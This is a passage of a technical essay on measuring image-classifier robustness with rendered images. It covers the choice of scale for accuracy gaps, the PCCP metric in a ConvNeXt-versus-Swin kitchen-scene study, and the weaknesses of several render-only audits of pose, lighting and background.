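If every gap were constant on some scale, each entry on that scale would be the sum of a term for the image type and a term for the view. Tilted photographs score higher than path-traced renders at the reference view (70 against 65), and path-traced renders from above score higher than tilted simple renders (45 against 35). If we add these two inequalities and cancel the shared terms, we find that photographs from above must score higher than simple renders at the reference view. They score lower (50 against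 55), so no order-preserving scale makes all the gaps constant. This check is called double cancellation, and a tester with two renderers and some photographs could run it, although passing it would not identify the right scale.

### When the scale does not matter

Economists have worked out exactly when parallel trends survive any change of scale. Roth and Sant'Anna (2022), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, considered outcomes such as wages, which a researcher could average in dollars, in logarithms or after any other strictly monotonic transformation. They proved that parallel trends hold for all these transformations if and only if the whole distribution moves in parallel. Let F(y) be the share of cases with an outcome of y or less. For images, in the earlier notation for photographs (P) and renders (R), the condition is

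F_P1(y) − F_P0(y) = F_R1(y) − F_R0(y), for every y

One half of the proof starts by assuming that averages move in parallel both on the original scale and after the researcher subtracts 1 from every outcome at or below some cut-off. The difference between the two averages is the share of cases at or below the cut-off, so that share must move in parallel too. This is true for any cut-off, so the whole distribution must move in parallel.

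Roth and Sant'Anna then showed that, to meet this condition, each of the four distributions must be a mixture, with weight θ on a distribution that depends only on the factor value and weight 1 − θ on one that depends only on the image type. In the simplest case for images, a fraction θ of the mugs render perfectly, so only the camera angle matters, while the rest render badly but are equally recognisable from every angle. Rendering and angle would then never affect the same mug. If θ is 1, there is no rendering gap, and if θ is 0, the factor has no effect. A real renderer seems unlikely to meet this condition by accident.

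The theorem matters for testers who report more than right and wrong answers. A classifier's margin is its score for the right label minus its highest score for any other, and its confidence is the probability it gives the right label. A gap that is constant in average confidence may not be constant in the average logarithm of confidence. Testers can sometimes show that Roth and Sant'Anna's condition fails without taking photographs at the changed factor value. Rearranging the equation gives the distribution that photographs would need to have there, and no share in that distribution can be negative. Suppose 30% of renders have margins between 2 and 4 at the reference condition and 10% do after the change, while 15% of reference photographs have margins in that range. The implied share for photographs after the change is 15 + 10 − 30 = −5%, which is impossible, so the condition fails and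 the choice of scale must matter.

Roth and Sant'Anna ran this test on US wages in states that did and did not raise their minimum wage. For 2007 to 2015, the implied number of jobs paying about $5 to $7 an hour was negative, and they rejected the condition. For 2010 to 2015 they could not reject it, but they stress that this does not establish that the condition holds.

The theorem isn't a problem for right-or-wrong answers. A transformation can only replace the scores 1 and 0 with two other numbers, such as 10 and −5, which only changes the units of the average. If the gap in accuracy is constant in percentage points, it stays constant in the new units. This doesn't contradict the mug example, because the tester calculates log-odds from the average of the answers, not from single answers (the log-odds of one right answer would be infinite). The problem with log-odds therefore comes from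 how a researcher models mean accuracy.

### Modelling accuracy in log-odds

The usual tool is logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of terms, here one for the image type, one for the factor value and one for their interaction. Ai and Norton (2003) pointed out in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* that the interaction's effect on the probability can have the opposite sign to its coefficient. Suppose accuracy on photographs falls from 90% to 80% as before, while accuracy on renders falls from 60% to 45%. The gap grows from 30 to 35 percentage points. It shrinks from 1.79 to 1.59 in log-odds, because the odds ratio is 0.55 for renders and 0.44 for photographs.

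Puhani (2012), in *The treatment effect, the cross difference, and the interaction term*, argued that the plain difference between the two drops is the wrong measure in such models, because it would not be zero even if the log-odds gap were constant. With a constant log-odds gap, accuracy on renders would have fallen to 40%, a drop 10 points larger than the one on photographs. It actually fell to 45%, a drop 5 points larger than the one on photographs, so renders did 5 points better than expected. A tester who assumed a constant gap in percentage points would have expected 50% and found renders 5 points worse. Barkowski argues that each calculation is correct under its own version of parallel trends, so the researcher has to decide which version is believable.

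Wooldridge (2023), in *Simple approaches to nonlinear difference-in-differences with panel data*, gives estimators for researchers who assume parallel trends on a transformed scale. For yes-or-no outcomes, Wooldridge (2026), in *Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences with Repeated Cross Sections*, recommends starting with the ordinary linear model, then checking the result with a simple nonlinear one. The paper's example is the effect of a US immigration enforcement programme on whether Hispanic citizens enrolled in food assistance. The linear model estimated a fall of 1.9 percentage points and the logistic model 1.7. After Wooldridge allowed for differing trends, the estimated falls were 3.7 and 4.6 points, respectively. Scales rarely disagree by many points when the changes are this small. The disagreement can be serious in stress tests, where drops of 20 points and equally large gaps are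 common.

### The case for each scale

Percentage points suit a tester who cares about the number of mistakes. A 10-point drop means 100 more errors per thousand images, whatever the starting accuracy. The change in average accuracy is also the average of the changes for each object when measured in points, but generally not when measured in log-odds. Suppose two kinds of mug are equally common, and moving the camera lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% for one and from 5% to 2.3% for the other. The odds ratio is about 4/9 for each kind, but average accuracy falls from 47.5% to 41.1%, an odds ratio of 0.77. A log-odds result can therefore depend on the mix of easy and hard objects even when the odds ratio is the same for every object. The gap between photographs and renders is constant in points when rendering turns the same number of correct answers into errors at each factor value. That would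 happen if 30 mugs in every 100 lost the handle in the render and the classifier would have recognised all 30 in photographs from either angle.

A constant ratio fits faults that affect images regardless of their difficulty. If a third of the meshes lose their textures at random and become unrecognisable, accuracy on renders is two-thirds of accuracy on photographs at every angle. PCCP, the share of correct answers at the reference condition that stay correct after the change, is close to the ratio scale.

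Log-odds suit a model in which the classifier answers correctly when its evidence for the right label passes a threshold. If the factor and the renderer each subtract a fixed amount of evidence, and the evidence varies between objects according to a bell-shaped logistic distribution, the gap is constant in log-odds. If the distribution is normal instead, the gap is constant on the very similar probit scale, which converts accuracy into standard deviations from 50%, so that 84% becomes 1. On either scale, a large difference in starting accuracy can't lead to predictions below 0% or above 100%.

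Some evidence suggests that accuracy is better compared on a transformed scale. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on a familiar test set against its accuracy on a different one. The points often lay close to a straight line, and much closer after a probit or logit (log-odds) transform of both axes. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of it, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. For 39 models that estimate the pose of household objects, it accounted for 97.5%. However, those models were trained on renders and the second test set contained renders with altered lighting and textures, so the result is not direct evidence about how accuracy on photographs relates to accuracy on renders.

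The advantage of the probit scale can also be modest. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compared fits for 66 ImageNet models. A straight line explained 98.8% of the variation on ordinary axes, with a maximum error of 4.4 points, and 99.8% on probit axes, with a maximum error of 1 point. But two joined straight lines on ordinary axes explained almost as much, 99.7%, and Mania and Sra suggest that the excellent probit fit might be due to chance.

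Even a perfect linear fit implies a constant gap only if its slope is exactly 1. In a theoretical model by Miller and colleagues, the slope depends on how the shift changes the separation between classes and the noise, and in one of their simulations it is 0.7. If a line with that slope, passing through 50% on both axes, related accuracy on photographs to accuracy on renders, then 90% and 80% on photographs would correspond to 81.5% and 72.2% on renders. Between those two points, the gap would shrink by a third on the probit scale, from 0.38 to 0.25, but would barely change in percentage points, from 8.5 to 7.8. The lines also compare many models on one pair of test sets, whereas the constant-gap assumption compares one model at several factor values. To apply the result to that assumption, a tester would need to know that the same line holds at every factor value.

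The linear relation does not always hold, even for a single pair. Models with 95% accuracy on images of tissue from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% on images from a new hospital. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to small photographs, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) also found no clear line in probit plots for several benchmarks, including one that alters the backgrounds of photographs. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relation stays curved after a probit transform when the data contain spurious correlations, and becomes straight when they don't. Spurious correlations make shortcuts possible, so the relation is least dependable in the cases that many stress tests are built to find.

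### What to report

A tester who has photographs and renders at both factor values should report all four accuracies so that readers can calculate the gap on any scale. More often, photographs from the changed condition are missing, and the tester should report both rendered accuracies and, where possible, accuracy on photographs at the reference condition. If the report gives only "a drop of 20 points", readers can't tell whether accuracy fell from 60% to 40%, which loses a third of the correct answers, or from 25% to 5%, which loses four-fifths.

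The contrast should appear in both percentage points and log-odds, with intervals clustered by asset. Log-odds are very sensitive to single cases when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model that names 40 out of 40 mugs correctly has infinite log-odds, so a common remedy is to add half a case to both the right and wrong counts. That gives 4.4 for 40 out of 40 and 3.3 for 39 out of 40, so one mug changes the log-odds more than a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% does.

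Reporting both scales matters most when a tester ranks models. If model A falls from 90% to 80% on renders and model B falls from 60% to 45%, B loses more in percentage points but A loses more in log-odds, so the tester can't say which is more robust without a reason to prefer one scale. If A had instead fallen to 40%, below B's 45%, it would have lost more than B on every order-preserving scale.

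## Counterfactual Simulation Testing: comparing models by retained correct answers

Ruiz and colleagues designed their kitchen experiment to test which of two kinds of image classifier handles changes in a scene better. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Testing, scores each network only on the answers it got right in an easy view. They argue that this keeps the rendering gap from affecting the comparison, and we can check that claim against the algebra.

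The classifiers were ConvNeXt and Swin, two of the leading networks of 2022. A convolutional network such as ConvNeXt passes small filters over the image, while a transformer such as Swin compares patches of the image with one another. Researchers had earlier credited transformers with greater robustness, but often after comparing them with convolutional networks that had older designs and training recipes. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, which copies much of the transformers' design but uses only convolutional layers. Ruiz and colleagues could therefore pair ConvNeXt with Swin at five matching levels of size and training data.

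### The kitchen scenes

Ruiz and colleagues built their images in ThreeDWorld, a simulator from MIT. Every object stands on a table in the same furnished kitchen. They dropped two classes, iPod and paintbrush, because all the networks did badly on them. They also dropped seven object models for low quality or inconsistent size. The remaining 92 object models cover 17 ImageNet classes unevenly, with 15 pillows and 10 computer mice but only one microwave and one cowboy hat. Each object model appears under 27 lighting environments, which range from dark to overexposed. The resulting 272,000 images make up the Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset.

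| Factor | Range | Reference condition |
|---|---|---|
| Object rotation | Full turn about the vertical axis, in 15° steps | Usual front view |
| Camera circling the object | Full circle, in 30° steps | Usual front view |
| Object size | Full size down to a fifth, in steps of 0.05 | Full size |
| Camera elevation | 0° (level) to 90° (overhead), in 5° steps | 45° |
| Occlusion | A bookend, a red die or a green L-shaped block slides across the view | No block |

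### A gap that differs between networks

Ruiz and colleagues rejected the simplest comparison, plotting each network's accuracy on renders against the factor, because two networks trained on photographs may adapt differently to renders. Their averages support this concern. In the table, "22k" marks networks first trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection than the usual ImageNet. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which a network's first choice is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its top five.

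| Pair (ConvNeXt / Swin) | ImageNet photographs, top-1 % | Renders, top-1 % | Renders, top-5 % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 82.1 / 81.2 | 24.7 / 21.1 | 46.7 / 41.1 |
| Small | 83.1 / 83.2 | 27.7 / 22.1 | 50.0 / 42.9 |
| Base | 83.8 / 83.5 | 23.5 / 22.7 | 50.2 / 45.2 |
| Base, 22k | 85.8 / 85.2 | 34.0 / 31.5 | 58.9 / 56.6 |
| Large, 22k | 86.6 / 86.3 | 43.1 / 36.3 | 67.6 / 61.4 |

In every pair, ConvNeXt had higher top-1 accuracy on the renders, by up to 6.8 points, although the two networks differed by at most 0.9 points on photographs.

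Much of the shortfall on renders comes from the hard conditions included in the averages. With objects at full size, top-5 accuracy in the Large pair was 93.8% for ConvNeXt and 90.5% for Swin, 26 and 29 points above their averages over the whole dataset.

Other renders also separate models that perform similarly on photographs. *PUG* found no statistically significant relationship between models' accuracy on ImageNet and on its renders. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compared ConvNeXt with ViT, the standard vision transformer, on the same renders. The medium-sized versions both scored 85.5% on ImageNet, but ConvNeXt scored 32.2% on the renders and ViT 29.4%. ConvNeXt was ahead in six of seven such pairings, while the two architectures did about equally well on average on several altered or harder versions of ImageNet. The rendering gap seems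 to depend on the model, though the renders also vary pose, size and lighting.

### Measuring what a network keeps

The paper's answer is PCCP, the proportion of correct conserved predictions. If R0 is again accuracy on renders at the reference condition, and B is the share of renders that the network gets right both there and after the change, then

PCCP = B / R0

If a network names 80 of 100 mugs correctly at the reference condition and 60 of those 80 from above, its PCCP is 75%. The other 20 mugs don't count, whatever the network calls them from above. Ruiz and colleagues averaged PCCP over objects and lighting and plotted it against the factor they varied, so a flatter curve means a more robust network.

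Ruiz and colleagues scored answers by top-5 because the kitchen contains other objects that are ImageNet classes. The dining table causes the most trouble because it is under every object. A network could recognise the cup with high confidence, rank the table slightly higher, and get no credit under top-1. They also published the top-1 curves but considered them too noisy to support conclusions. Their reason for using top-5 is sensible, but the findings therefore concern whether the right label stays in the top five, and a cup that slips from first place to fifth counts as a conserved answer.

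### What happened to the two networks

All the networks lost many correct answers when the scene changed. When the camera moved from 45° to directly overhead, the best network, the Large ConvNeXt, kept about 73% of its correct answers. At high angles, every ConvNeXt kept more than its Swin counterpart. Near table level the results were mixed, and the Small ConvNeXt did very badly. Some of the loss would happen with photographs too, since a plate seen from table level is little more than a line.

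Object size produced the largest differences between ConvNeXt and Swin, but only in some pairs. ConvNeXt kept far more correct answers on small objects in the Small, Base-22k and Large pairs. In the Base-22k and Large pairs, the difference became large once objects shrank below 0.6 of full size. In the Tiny and Base pairs, the two models performed almost the same, with Swin slightly ahead on the smallest objects.

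ConvNeXt also did better when the camera circled the object, except between 150° and 180° in the Base-22k pair. Circling changes both the view and the light on the visible side, so Ruiz and colleagues ran a second test in which the camera and lights stayed still and the object turned. ConvNeXt still led on average, but by less, and they inferred that part of its earlier advantage came from handling changes in lighting better. That is plausible, but a circling camera also changes the part of the kitchen behind the object, so the background could explain some of the difference.

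When the block stood directly in front of the object, every Swin network kept more correct answers than its twin, and Swin was slightly ahead for many of the milder occlusions. Ruiz and colleagues also tested occlusion on photographs by deleting random patches from ImageNet images. They found Swin slightly more robust when less than half the image was missing and much more robust beyond that. Deleted patches only crudely imitate one object blocking another, but this test used no renderer, so it lends some support to the results from rendered images.

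The supplement repeats the tests with Swin V2, a revised version of Swin that needs larger input images, and reports that the two versions respond almost identically to occlusion. But it also reports that Swin V2 is less robust to occlusion than ConvNeXt, which is the opposite of the main finding for Swin. Unless the differences are very small, one of these two statements is wrong.

### Which gap PCCP cancels

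Failures are nested when a network also got right, before the change, every render it gets right after the change. In that case B equals R1, the accuracy after the change, and PCCP is R1 / R0. If accuracy on renders is the same fraction of accuracy on photographs at both factor values, the fraction cancels and PCCP is the same for both kinds of image, but a constant gap in percentage points does not cancel.

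Suppose two networks both fall from 90% to 70% on photographs, so each keeps 78% of its correct answers. One has a constant rendering gap of 10 points and falls from 80% to 60% on renders, a PCCP of 75%. The other has a constant gap of 30 points and falls from 60% to 40%, a PCCP of 67%. The networks are equally robust, but the one with the larger gap gets a lower PCCP, which is the error the method was meant to prevent. Subtracting accuracies gives a drop of 20 points for both. Both calculations would be misleading if the gap were constant in log-odds rather than in percentage points.

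PCCP works best when rendering makes a random share of the meshes unrecognisable from every angle and does not affect the rest. PCCP excludes the unrecognisable meshes because the model misclassifies them at the reference condition, so it is right even if failures are not nested.

### Luck counts against the weaker network

Failures are unlikely to be perfectly nested, and the invented counts below show what can happen when they aren't. In the last two rows, the factor has no effect on accuracy, and whether a network is right after the change is independent of whether it was right before.

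| Per 100 renders | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times | Accuracy | PCCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested failures | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60% → 40% | 67% |
| No effect, weaker network | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 60% → 60% | 60% |
| No effect, stronger network | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 90% → 90% | 90% |

The weaker network in the second row lost no accuracy, yet its PCCP is lower than that of the network in the first row, which lost 20 points. This is because PCCP counts the 24 answers that changed from right to wrong but not the 24 that changed from wrong to right. The stronger network is also unaffected by the factor, but its PCCP is 90% because it had fewer lucky correct answers to lose.

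Full independence is an extreme case. If accuracy is a at both factor values and the correlation between the two answers is ρ, then

PCCP = 1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − a)

With a correlation of 0.5, an unaffected network retains 80% of its correct answers if its accuracy is 60%, and 95% if its accuracy is 90%. The shortfall from 100% is proportional to the error rate at the reference condition, so a network that does poorly on renders looks fragile even when the factor has no effect on it.

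A classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so luck here means sensitivity to incidental details, such as where a highlight falls. The kitchen results show signs of this sensitivity in their irregular rotation curves, which arose partly because some objects had very hard views within small ranges of angle. Ruiz and colleagues also calculated the proportion of all predictions that stayed the same, whether right or wrong. When a block appeared, ConvNeXt changed its answers more than Swin did, and the researchers concluded that nearby objects influence ConvNeXt more. Some of ConvNeXt's wrong answers became right, so failures in the occlusion test were not nested. PCCP gave ConvNeXt no credit for these corrections.

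In the Large pair, this bias is probably small. With reference accuracies of 93.8% and 90.5%, two unaffected networks would differ in PCCP by 3.3 points if their answers were independent, and by half that if the correlation were 0.5. Neither difference could explain a large advantage on small objects. The bias also favours the network with the higher reference accuracy, which was ConvNeXt in this pair, so it cannot explain why Swin did better under occlusion.

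### Each network sits a different exam

PCCP is also calculated on a separate set of images for each network, which can favour the weaker one. Suppose network A recognises 90 of 100 mugs from the side and network B recognises only the 50 easiest. From above, both recognise exactly those 50. A then has a PCCP of 56% and B has 100%, although A is better from the side and equally good from above. B's score correctly describes its change, since it lost nothing, but A's score is lower because of 40 mugs that B never recognised from either angle.

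One remedy is to score both networks only on the renders that both get right at the reference condition. In this example, each would then keep all 50. But the result describes only objects that are easy for both networks, and the selection doesn't correct for luck. The two unaffected networks in the table would still score 60% and 90% after the same selection, because one correct answer would not predict another.

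Researchers can instead use a third model to select the test objects. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny started with about 30 3D objects and kept the 17 that ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, named correctly in at least 90% of near-upright renders. They then tested 38 networks on the same images of those objects, and most scored above 80% on the near-upright ones. With this method, the selection no longer depends on the answers of the networks being compared, though a network that resembles ResNet-50 may have an advantage.

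To account for luck, the tester also has to count the answers that change from wrong to right. Subtracting answers lost from answers gained gives R1 − R0, the ordinary within-render contrast. A tester who expects a multiplicative gap can instead divide R1 by R0, which gives 100% for both unaffected networks in the table. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of ratio to compare 326 image models, dividing accuracy on altered images by accuracy on ordinary ones. Several vision-language models scored above 1 on images from unfamiliar domains, such as sketches, because they were more accurate on those test sets than on ordinary photographs. PCCP cannot show such an improvement because it never exceeds 100%. Publishing all four counts, as in the table, would let readers calculate any of these measures.

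### The authors' defence

Ruiz and colleagues knew that PCCP needs a high starting accuracy, so they chose the easiest view as the reference condition and used objects that are easy to classify. They cite the networks' high accuracy on those objects in the usual pose under ideal lighting. If the networks classify nearly every render correctly at the reference condition, few images drop out and chance has little effect. But the reference condition fixes only the factor under test. The average still includes the 27 lighting environments, and even the easiest view may be hard to classify in the dark or overexposed ones.

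In a more direct test, reported in the supplement, Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) all the networks on renders of the same objects in the usual pose under one bright light, then repeated the object-rotation test. The fine-tuning should raise accuracy at the reference condition and shrink the difference between the networks there. ConvNeXt still performed better, so its lead in rotation probably doesn't come from starting out more accurate on renders. The performance of a few small ConvNeXt networks collapsed when the object faced directly away, which Ruiz and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the front view.

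However, fine-tuning cannot show that the rendering gap stays constant as the object turns, because the networks were trained only on the front of each object. If the back of the microwave has a poor texture, the networks first encountered that flaw during the test, and it could still lower one network's accuracy more than the other's.

The paper lists two limitations. Results from simulated images can be hard to generalise to the real world, and general claims about convolutional networks and transformers are difficult to make because both kinds of model keep changing. The paper presents its realistic renderer and counterfactual questions as partial answers to the first problem, and the close matching of ConvNeXt and Swin as an answer to the second.

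### Later results for the same architectures

Other studies from the same year or later found no consistent advantage for either architecture. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) found in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* that ConvNeXt could match or beat the best transformers of the time, but they declared no clear winner. Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks, including ConvNeXt and Swin, and concluded that architecture made little difference to how well a network handled unusual poses. In 2026, Galella and colleagues found that ConvNeXt's pattern of sensitivity to scene factors resembled that of transformers more than that of older convolutional networks.

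Tests on photographs give some support to the result on size. When Vishniakov and colleagues enlarged ImageNet photographs threefold and cropped the centre, accuracy fell to 68.5% for the medium-sized ConvNeXt and 54.8% for the matching ViT. Both had started at 85.5%, so differences in baseline accuracy can't bias the comparison. But this test used ViT instead of Swin and made objects larger, whereas the kitchen test made them smaller. Also, among medium-sized networks trained to match images with captions, ViT did slightly better than ConvNeXt.

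*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) has the best photographs for studying occlusion. Its 88,000 images of 23 kinds of object come from videos in which real things block the view. Transformers, including Swin, were more accurate on these images than convolutional networks, but the convolutional networks were older designs such as ResNet and ResNeXt, so the result is little evidence about ConvNeXt. In the patch-deletion test, ConvNeXt kept much of its accuracy with half the image missing, while an earlier study had found that ResNet-50 and three other older networks lost nearly all of theirs with about 40% missing.

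Hesse and colleagues compared transformers with convolutional networks introduced since 2020, matched for size and equal in average accuracy. The transformers kept 69% of their accuracy on corrupted photographs, and the convolutional networks kept 62%. The researchers advise caution because they could control fewer variables here than in their other comparisons. A later version of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, came third of 326 models in their overall ranking.

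The effect of training data is more consistent. In the kitchen scenes, larger networks and those trained on more varied images kept more of their correct answers under all five factors. Such networks would have a higher PCCP anyway if they start from higher accuracy. But Abbas and Deny, who measured the drop in percentage points, also found that networks trained on very large datasets did best on unusual poses. Hesse and colleagues, who used ratios, found that more training data improved most of the qualities they measured.

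## Render-only audits of pose, lighting and background, 2019 to 2026

Ruiz and colleagues could compare every hard view of a kitchen object with an easy view of the same object. Many render-only audits have no such baseline, or have one that differs from the test images in several ways at once. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in 2019, reports an early render-only audit. Later audits include those by Leclerc and colleagues (2021) and Galella and colleagues (2026), and the ImageNet part of *PUG* (2023).

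| Audit | Objects | Models tested | Easy reference condition | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcorn and colleagues | 30 | Mainly Inception-v3 | Upright, level views on white | Rotation, position and distance together; light at three levels |
| Leclerc and colleagues | 16 classes | ResNet-18 | Easy pose on white; for texture, the original surface | Background, texture, orientation, zoom |
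| *PUG* | 724, from 151 classes | 13 | Accuracy not reported | One factor at a time |
| Galella and colleagues | 100 of their 560 classes | 20 | None | Nine factors together |

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, including the 20 that Galella and colleagues tested in 2026. The scores are therefore of historical interest, but the designs still matter because an audit of a newer model could have the same weaknesses.

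### Random poses of traffic objects

Alcorn and colleagues bought about a hundred 3D models and kept the best 30, which were 20 vehicles and ten other objects, such as a traffic light and a park bench. Each model had to look real to people and be recognised with high confidence by Inception-v3, a Google classifier that scored 77.5% on ImageNet photographs. The researchers rendered 36 common views of each object, with the object upright, at three distances and 12 rotations spaced 30 degrees apart. Inception-v3 classified 83.2% of these views correctly. This accuracy is partly due to the selection, which excluded objects that Inception-v3 did not recognise with high confidence.

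In the main test, the researchers rotated each object at random and placed it at a random point in the camera's view, over a wide range of distances. They made a million renders of each object at each of three light levels. The classifier's median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. It recognised 49.9% of the umbrella renders but only 0.29% of the jeep renders.

The 80-point fall from 83.2% to 3.09% does not measure the effect of pose alone. The higher figure is a mean and the lower one is a median. The mean over random poses, calculated from the published figures for each object, is 7.1%. The two sets of images also came from different renderers, with different lighting and backdrops (white for the common views, grey for the random ones). The random poses changed distance as well as rotation. Most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera, so some of the loss occurred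 because objects were too small in the image.

In a second experiment, which gives a cleaner contrast, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 random poses of each object that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. They then changed one pose setting at a time to 100 new values, keeping the renderer, backdrop and light the same. The failure rates below are medians across objects.

| Setting changed | Share of answers that became wrong |
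|---|---|
| Position, left or right | 42% |
| Position, up or down | 49% |
| Yaw (turning about the vertical axis) | 69% |
| Roll (tipping sideways) | 81% |
| Distance | 81% |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) | 83% |

Like PCCP, these rates can overstate the damage because some of the correct starting answers were lucky. Moving the object sideways made 42% of the correct answers wrong, and a shift of two pixels was sometimes enough. Such shifts barely change which parts of the object are visible, although they can push some of it out of the picture. So a good part of the 83% for pitch may come from general fragility rather than unfamiliar views.

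Applying the random-pose result to photographs requires assuming that the rendering gap is the same for the underside of a bus as for its front. The quality check does not support this assumption, because it used only level views of upright objects. Nobody tested whether the classifier could recognise well-modelled undersides.

When the researchers repeated the random search with three soccer balls, Inception-v3 was wrong only 4–5% of the time, so the grey backdrop, the renderer and the range of distances don't cause high error rates by themselves. But a soccer ball has no underside that a modeler might neglect, so this result can't show that the other meshes were well modeled from every angle. The error rates were 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball, which shows that a round shape alone doesn't ensure accurate classification.

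Alcorn and colleagues also trained AlexNet, an older classifier, on misclassified renders of the 30 objects. Its median error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, so most of the renders must have contained enough information to tell the objects apart. However, AlexNet may have used the grey backdrop to rule out the other ImageNet classes, which would have made the task much easier. On seven new objects from the same classes, its error was still 89.2%. Perfect accuracy was not a realistic standard, because the researchers describe assigning an arbitrary pose to an object class as an ill-posed task.

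AlexNet and ResNet-50 also misclassified more than 99% of the renders on which Inception-v3 had been confidently wrong. The failures are therefore not peculiar to Inception-v3, but they could still come from a fault in the renders, because all three networks were tested on the same meshes. Comparisons with photographs give more direct evidence, and Alcorn's and Leclerc's teams both made them on small samples.

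### Why the lighting result says so little

Alcorn and colleagues ran the random-pose test under bright, medium and dark light. For each object, they calculated accuracy at each light level and recorded the largest difference between any two. The median of these differences was 2.29 percentage points.

That is large relative to the median accuracy, which was only 3.09%. Suppose accuracy on one object was 4.3% in bright light, 3.0% in medium light and 2.0% in the dark. The largest difference is only 2.3 points, but the classifier loses more than half of its correct answers between bright light and the dark. The same change in odds would lower a classifier's accuracy from 83% to 69%.

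Accuracy had little room to fall, but lighting clearly changed the wrong answers the classifier gave. The researchers listed the 50 most frequent labels for each object at each of the three lighting levels. For the median object, only 47% of the labels on these lists appeared on all three.

Alcorn and colleagues conclude only that changing the light would not help the classifier recognise objects in unusual poses, and their data support this. The data cannot show that Inception-v3 is robust to lighting. To test that, they would have needed to vary the light on upright objects that the classifier usually recognised. Even then, the test would have covered brightness but not direction, because the directional lamp always pointed straight down. The constant-gap assumption would also have to hold between bright and dark scenes, which requires the renderer to be as realistic in shadow as in full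 light.

### Clutter, context and texture in 3DB

Leclerc and colleagues used their 3DB software to place a coffee mug in 408 panoramic environments, at random positions and angles. ResNet-18 was most accurate in environments with tags such as "skies", "field" and "mountain", and least accurate in those with tags such as "indoor", "city" and "building". If the model relied on the usual surroundings of mugs, it should have done best indoors.

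The researchers suggest that the best backgrounds were simply uncluttered. They measured clutter with an edge-detection filter and found that the mug was harder to recognise against backgrounds with more edges. Some backgrounds also led to answers naming objects that weren't there. The second most common answer was "birdhouse" for the mug by a pond and "traffic light" for the mug on a sidewalk.

So clutter can outweigh the benefit of context. ResNet-18 still seems to use context, since its predictions for the same mug changed when the researchers changed the liquid inside it. A cluttered kitchen might help the classifier by making a mug more likely but hurt it more by adding other objects it could label instead, and this experiment measured only the net effect.

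As in the comparison of "gray pier" with "factory yard", the light from each panorama may also explain the difference. A tester could separate the effects of light and backdrop by taking each from a different panorama. When both come from the same panorama, the constant-gap assumption has to cover both effects, so the mug would have to look equally real under every panorama's light and equally well placed in every scene.

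The experiment also lacks a usable reference condition. The accuracy figures for white backgrounds come from easy poses and those for panoramas come from random poses, so subtracting one from the other would mix the effects of background and pose. The only valid comparisons are between two panoramas, and even these may not apply to every object. In 20 of the environments, the background mattered much more for an orange and a lemon than for a tennis ball.

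The effect of a background can also depend on the zoom. At double zoom, ResNet-18 was generally very accurate on the orange but failed in one well-lit mountain scene.

The texture experiment has a much better baseline. The researchers took renders that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and replaced each object's surface with one of seven animal skins, such as crocodile or zebra. Accuracy fell by 90–95% with every skin. Losing answers that were correct by luck can hardly explain most of a fall this large.

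The constant-gap assumption is hard even to state here, because photographs of crocodile-skin mugs are scarce. The wrapped skins might look less real than the original surfaces, for instance because they stretch over a handle. But that fault would not by itself explain which wrong answers the classifier gave. Its predictions usually matched the animal skin better than the object's shape, as expected if it relied on texture. The pitcher was an exception. The classifier most often labelled it "vase", perhaps because vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the classifier had to learn their shape.

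The researchers found that accuracy on round objects (tennis balls and baseballs) changed little with orientation, while accuracy on a drill varied widely. This agrees with the soccer-ball result and has the same limitation.

### PUG: ImageNet and the missing baseline

The ImageNet part of *PUG* covers far more objects, but it reports accuracy averaged over all values of a factor and doesn't give a separate figure for the easy view. The table shows some of the results, in percent. Yaw, pitch and roll are rotations of the object. DINOv2 was trained on images without labels, and CLIP and BLIP on images with captions.

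| Model | ImageNet photographs | Yaw | Pitch | Roll | Size | Texture | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 35.3 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.4 | 30.4 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 8.9 | 34.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.3 | 45.1 | 26.7 | 25.6 | 39.7 | 31.1 | 14.1 | 32.8 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 6.1 | 30.9 |
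| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 29.0 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 33.0 |
| BLIP | – | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Swin scores 83.6% on ImageNet and 35.3% for pitch in *PUG*. The 48-point difference includes the rendering gap and the different selection of objects as well as the change in pitch. A within-render contrast would compare the pitch score with R0, the accuracy on renders at the reference condition, which *PUG* doesn't give. Without R0, a model that fell from 95% to 35% when objects tipped over can't be distinguished from one that scored 35% throughout.

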